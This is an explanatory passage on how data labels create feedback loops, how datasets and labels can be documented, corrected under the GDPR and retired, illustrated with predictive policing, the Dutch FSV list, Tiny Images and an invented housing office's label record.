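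A label can create a feedback loop, in which the label leads to closer attention, the attention produces more records, and the records seem to confirm the label. Policing is the standard example. Suppose two districts, east and west, have the same amount of crime. Residents of each district report 50 incidents a year, and a patrol finds another 30 wherever it works. By chance, the records start with 52 incidents in the east and 48 in the west. Each year the police send the patrol to the district with the higher running total.

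| | New records, east | New records, west | Running total, east | Running total, west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 52 | 48 |
| Year 1 | 80 | 50 | 132 | 98 |
| Year 2 | 80 | 50 | 212 | 148 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 50 | 292 | 198 |

After three years, the police have 47 per cent more incidents on file for the east. An analyst who tested the forecast "more crime in the east" against each year's new records would find it correct every time.

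In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing tool, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with many Black and Latino residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When the researchers assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted crime in the same places with increasing confidence. This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the tool.

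In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically why this happens. In their model, the more crimes police have already found in a district, the more likely they are to go there. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, officers eventually spend nearly all their time in it. Incidents reported by residents slow the process but do not stop it. The researchers propose giving less weight to an incident that officers discover in a district they were very likely to visit anyway. This works only if the police sometimes visit the other district. In the invented example above, the analyst could not use any reweighting to learn what a patrol would have found in the west.

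A label that brings help can have the same effect. In the invented housing office, suppose any visit has a one in ten chance of revealing a new problem. A caseworker who visits a tenant 50 times a year will record about five problems a year. An officer who visits an equally needy neighbour twice a year will record about one problem every five years. If the office renewed its labels by counting recorded problems, tenants with a caseworker would nearly always keep theirs, and their neighbours would rarely get one. The office should compare tenants by giving both groups the same interview.

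### Four ways to document a label

About 100,000 FSV records came from older systems, and the tax authority could no longer trace their original source. Researchers have proposed several kinds of document to prevent this sort of loss. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets in 2018, and Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data the same year. The Data Hazards project, which Natalie Zelenka and Nina Di Cara started in Britain, uses warning symbols modelled on those for chemicals. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), by Milagros Miceli and colleagues, extends this documentation to the work of labelling itself.

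| Document | What it covers | What it could have added to FSV |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains, which uses suit it and who maintains it | The purpose, the sources and a deletion date |
| Data statement | Whose language a dataset contains, and who selected and annotated it | Who wrote the free-text notes |
| Data hazard label | A short warning, such as "ranks or classifies people" | A caution on the search screen |
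| Record of the production process | Instructions, changes to them, and questions and decisions during the work | That staff ticked "fraud" by default, and their reason |

Ciston notes that a datasheet helps people decide whether a dataset suits a new purpose. However, its author may not know what the people who applied the labels were thinking. A hazard label takes seconds to read but has no room for details. Of the four, only the record of the production process is designed mainly to capture the kind of office habit that did so much damage in FSV.

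Miceli and colleagues developed this idea over two and a half years with data workers at annotation firms in Bulgaria and Argentina. They conducted 33 interviews, ran five design workshops and built prototypes. They concluded that a document has to be useful to the workers as well as the client, for example by giving workers an explanation of what a project is for and a way to send questions back to the client. Otherwise it is one more form to fill in, and managers may use it to monitor workers. They showed what such a document needs, but not whether it leads to better labels.

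Developers often leave documentation incomplete. In a 2024 study, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. Developers had filled in every recommended section for 86 per cent of the 100 most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9 per cent of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data, where warnings belong, made up only about 2 per cent of the text in the popular datasets' descriptions.

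Some evidence suggests that people read a datasheet if they have one. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and also gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. But they were in a study and had no deadline. Neither study covers people like the tax authority's counter staff, who saw only a name on a list. A sentence beside the label would probably help them more than a complete datasheet in another folder.

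### The right to correct a label

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people several rights over labels that organisations attach to them. They can:

- see the data an organisation holds about them and learn where it came from and who has received it (Article 15);
- have inaccurate data corrected and, in some circumstances, have data deleted (Articles 16 and 17);
- object to certain uses of their data (Article 21); and
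- ask for a person to review certain important decisions that software made alone (Article 22).

An organisation normally has one month to answer a request. Under Article 19, it must also tell everyone who received the data about a correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That duty is hard to meet without a list of recipients. The tax authority had to search its mailboxes years later to compile one.

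All these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know about the label. They also work better for facts than for judgements. A tenant can use her passport to prove that the date of birth in her file is wrong, but if an officer has written that she is "coping well", the office can reply that this was the officer's opinion. The European Court of Justice held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data. In 2017 it took a broader view and ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam were the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers after the exam.

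Labels that software infers, such as risk scores, are even harder to challenge, because no document proves that a prediction was wrong when it was made. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 for a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to justify in advance why their data are a relevant and reliable basis for an important conclusion about someone. The law does not contain such a right, though the courts have extended existing protections. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, does not apply where an official really weighs other evidence.

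The rights also belong to individuals, so they don't address errors that affect a group. One tenant on the south estate can ask the office to reconsider her case, but she can't see that officers overlook half of her neighbours in need. She also has little to correct if her file contains no label. A service that provides help should therefore send its decision and the reason to everyone it assesses, including those it turns down.

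A good appeal procedure requires less proof than the law does. Tenants should be able to disagree with a label without showing which fact is wrong, and somebody other than the first officer should review it. The office should also count appeals by estate. Few appeals from the south could mean that the labels there are good, or that the letter went out only in English.

Tenants may want even a helpful label removed. A tenant who needed a caseworker after a bereavement may not want every official she meets for the next ten years to know it. In *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) examine a journalist's request to use software to count children in family videos on YouTube, in support of stricter regulation. They warn that work meant to protect people can expose them further and entrench other people's accounts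 of them.

### Retiring labels and datasets

Tiny Images was a collection of about 80 million photographs, each 32 pixels wide and high. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in the 2000s by taking nouns from WordNet, the database that also supplied ImageNet's categories, and downloading pictures that search engines returned for each. Nobody checked the nouns for slurs. In 2020 Prabhu and Birhane reported that the dataset contained racist and misogynistic labels, and its makers withdrew it within days. They explained that the pictures were too small and too numerous to inspect by eye, and asked everyone to delete their copies.

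They could not make anyone do so. Other researchers had long since used Tiny Images to create CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, smaller collections with new labels, which remain among the most widely used in the field. The new labels cover things like aeroplanes and frogs, so they do not repeat the slurs. But as this case shows, a dataset's contents can survive under another name, and the people who use them may never see a notice about the original.

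For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of photographs of people. The makers of two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019, but researchers continued to use both through copies and derived datasets that were still online. Some may not have known about the withdrawal, since the makers had given little explanation. Ciston suggests other reasons why people keep using a dataset they know to be harmful: it may seem to work well, their colleagues use it, or it is the easiest one to get.

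In 2022, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues proposed a procedure for withdrawing datasets. The makers of a dataset would publish their reasons and a timetable, explain what users should do with copies and derived versions, and offer a way to appeal. A central register would list withdrawn datasets, and conferences would check submitted papers against it. An organisation can do the same for its own labels on a smaller scale, and is more likely to succeed because it can instruct its staff.

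Closing a database does not remove the copies people have taken from it. Staff regularly exported FSV data to spreadsheets, and in 2023 a Dutch member of parliament asked whether parts of FSV still existed on local drives, in e-mails and on USB sticks, according to a record of the Tweede Kamer. If developers trained a model on a label that has since been withdrawn, deleting the label won't change the model's formula. They have to retrain the model without the label or stop using the model.

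### A one-page record for the housing office

Suppose the managers of the invented housing office have found money for interpreters, and a second round of interviews has brought the gap between the estates below the managers' limit of 10 percentage points. The office can now use the officers' answers to assign caseworkers, but first the designer writes a one-page record.

| | Record for the label "weekly visits recommended" |
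|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which tenants are offered a caseworker. |
| Author | The head of housing is responsible for the label. Housing officers apply it after a home visit. |
| Evidence | The officer's reason, in the visit note. We also compared officers' answers with independent interviews of 200 tenants on each estate. |
| Known errors | Officers missed 8 of 40 tenants in high need in the north and 11 of 40 in the south. With so few cases, the true gap could be well over 10 points. Officers may also miss problems that tenants hide. |
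| Permitted uses | Offering caseworkers, and counting how many we need. Not for evictions, rent collection or fraud checks. Not for training software without a new test. |
| Who has it | The tenant, the officer, the caseworker and their manager. We log every copy that leaves this system. |
| Correction | Any tenant can ask for a second opinion. A different officer will visit within four weeks, with an interpreter if needed. We will send any change to everyone on the log. |
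| Review date | 1 June every year, with new interviews on both estates. |
| Expiry | Each answer expires 12 months after the visit. The label itself ends after three years unless the head of housing renews it in writing. |

The expiry rule needs more care here than in a fraud list, where an old suspicion should disappear. If a "yes" expired unnoticed, a tenant could lose her caseworker because an officer was on holiday. The software therefore reminds the officer two months before the label expires, and visits continue until somebody has seen the tenant. An expired "no" changes to "not assessed".

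Few caseworkers will open the full page, so the designer puts three items from it next to the label on their screen: the date of the visit, the officer's reason and the words "not for evictions, rent collection or fraud checks". She also removes the button that exports the list to a spreadsheet.

A month after the launch, the evictions team asks for the names of everyone with a "yes", so that it can treat them gently. The team may be sincere, but the officers promised tenants that their answers would be used differently. The designer has no authority to refuse, so she passes the request to the head of housing, whose name is on the record. To treat tenants gently, the team can ask each one, before taking action, whether she has a caseworker and would like that person involved.
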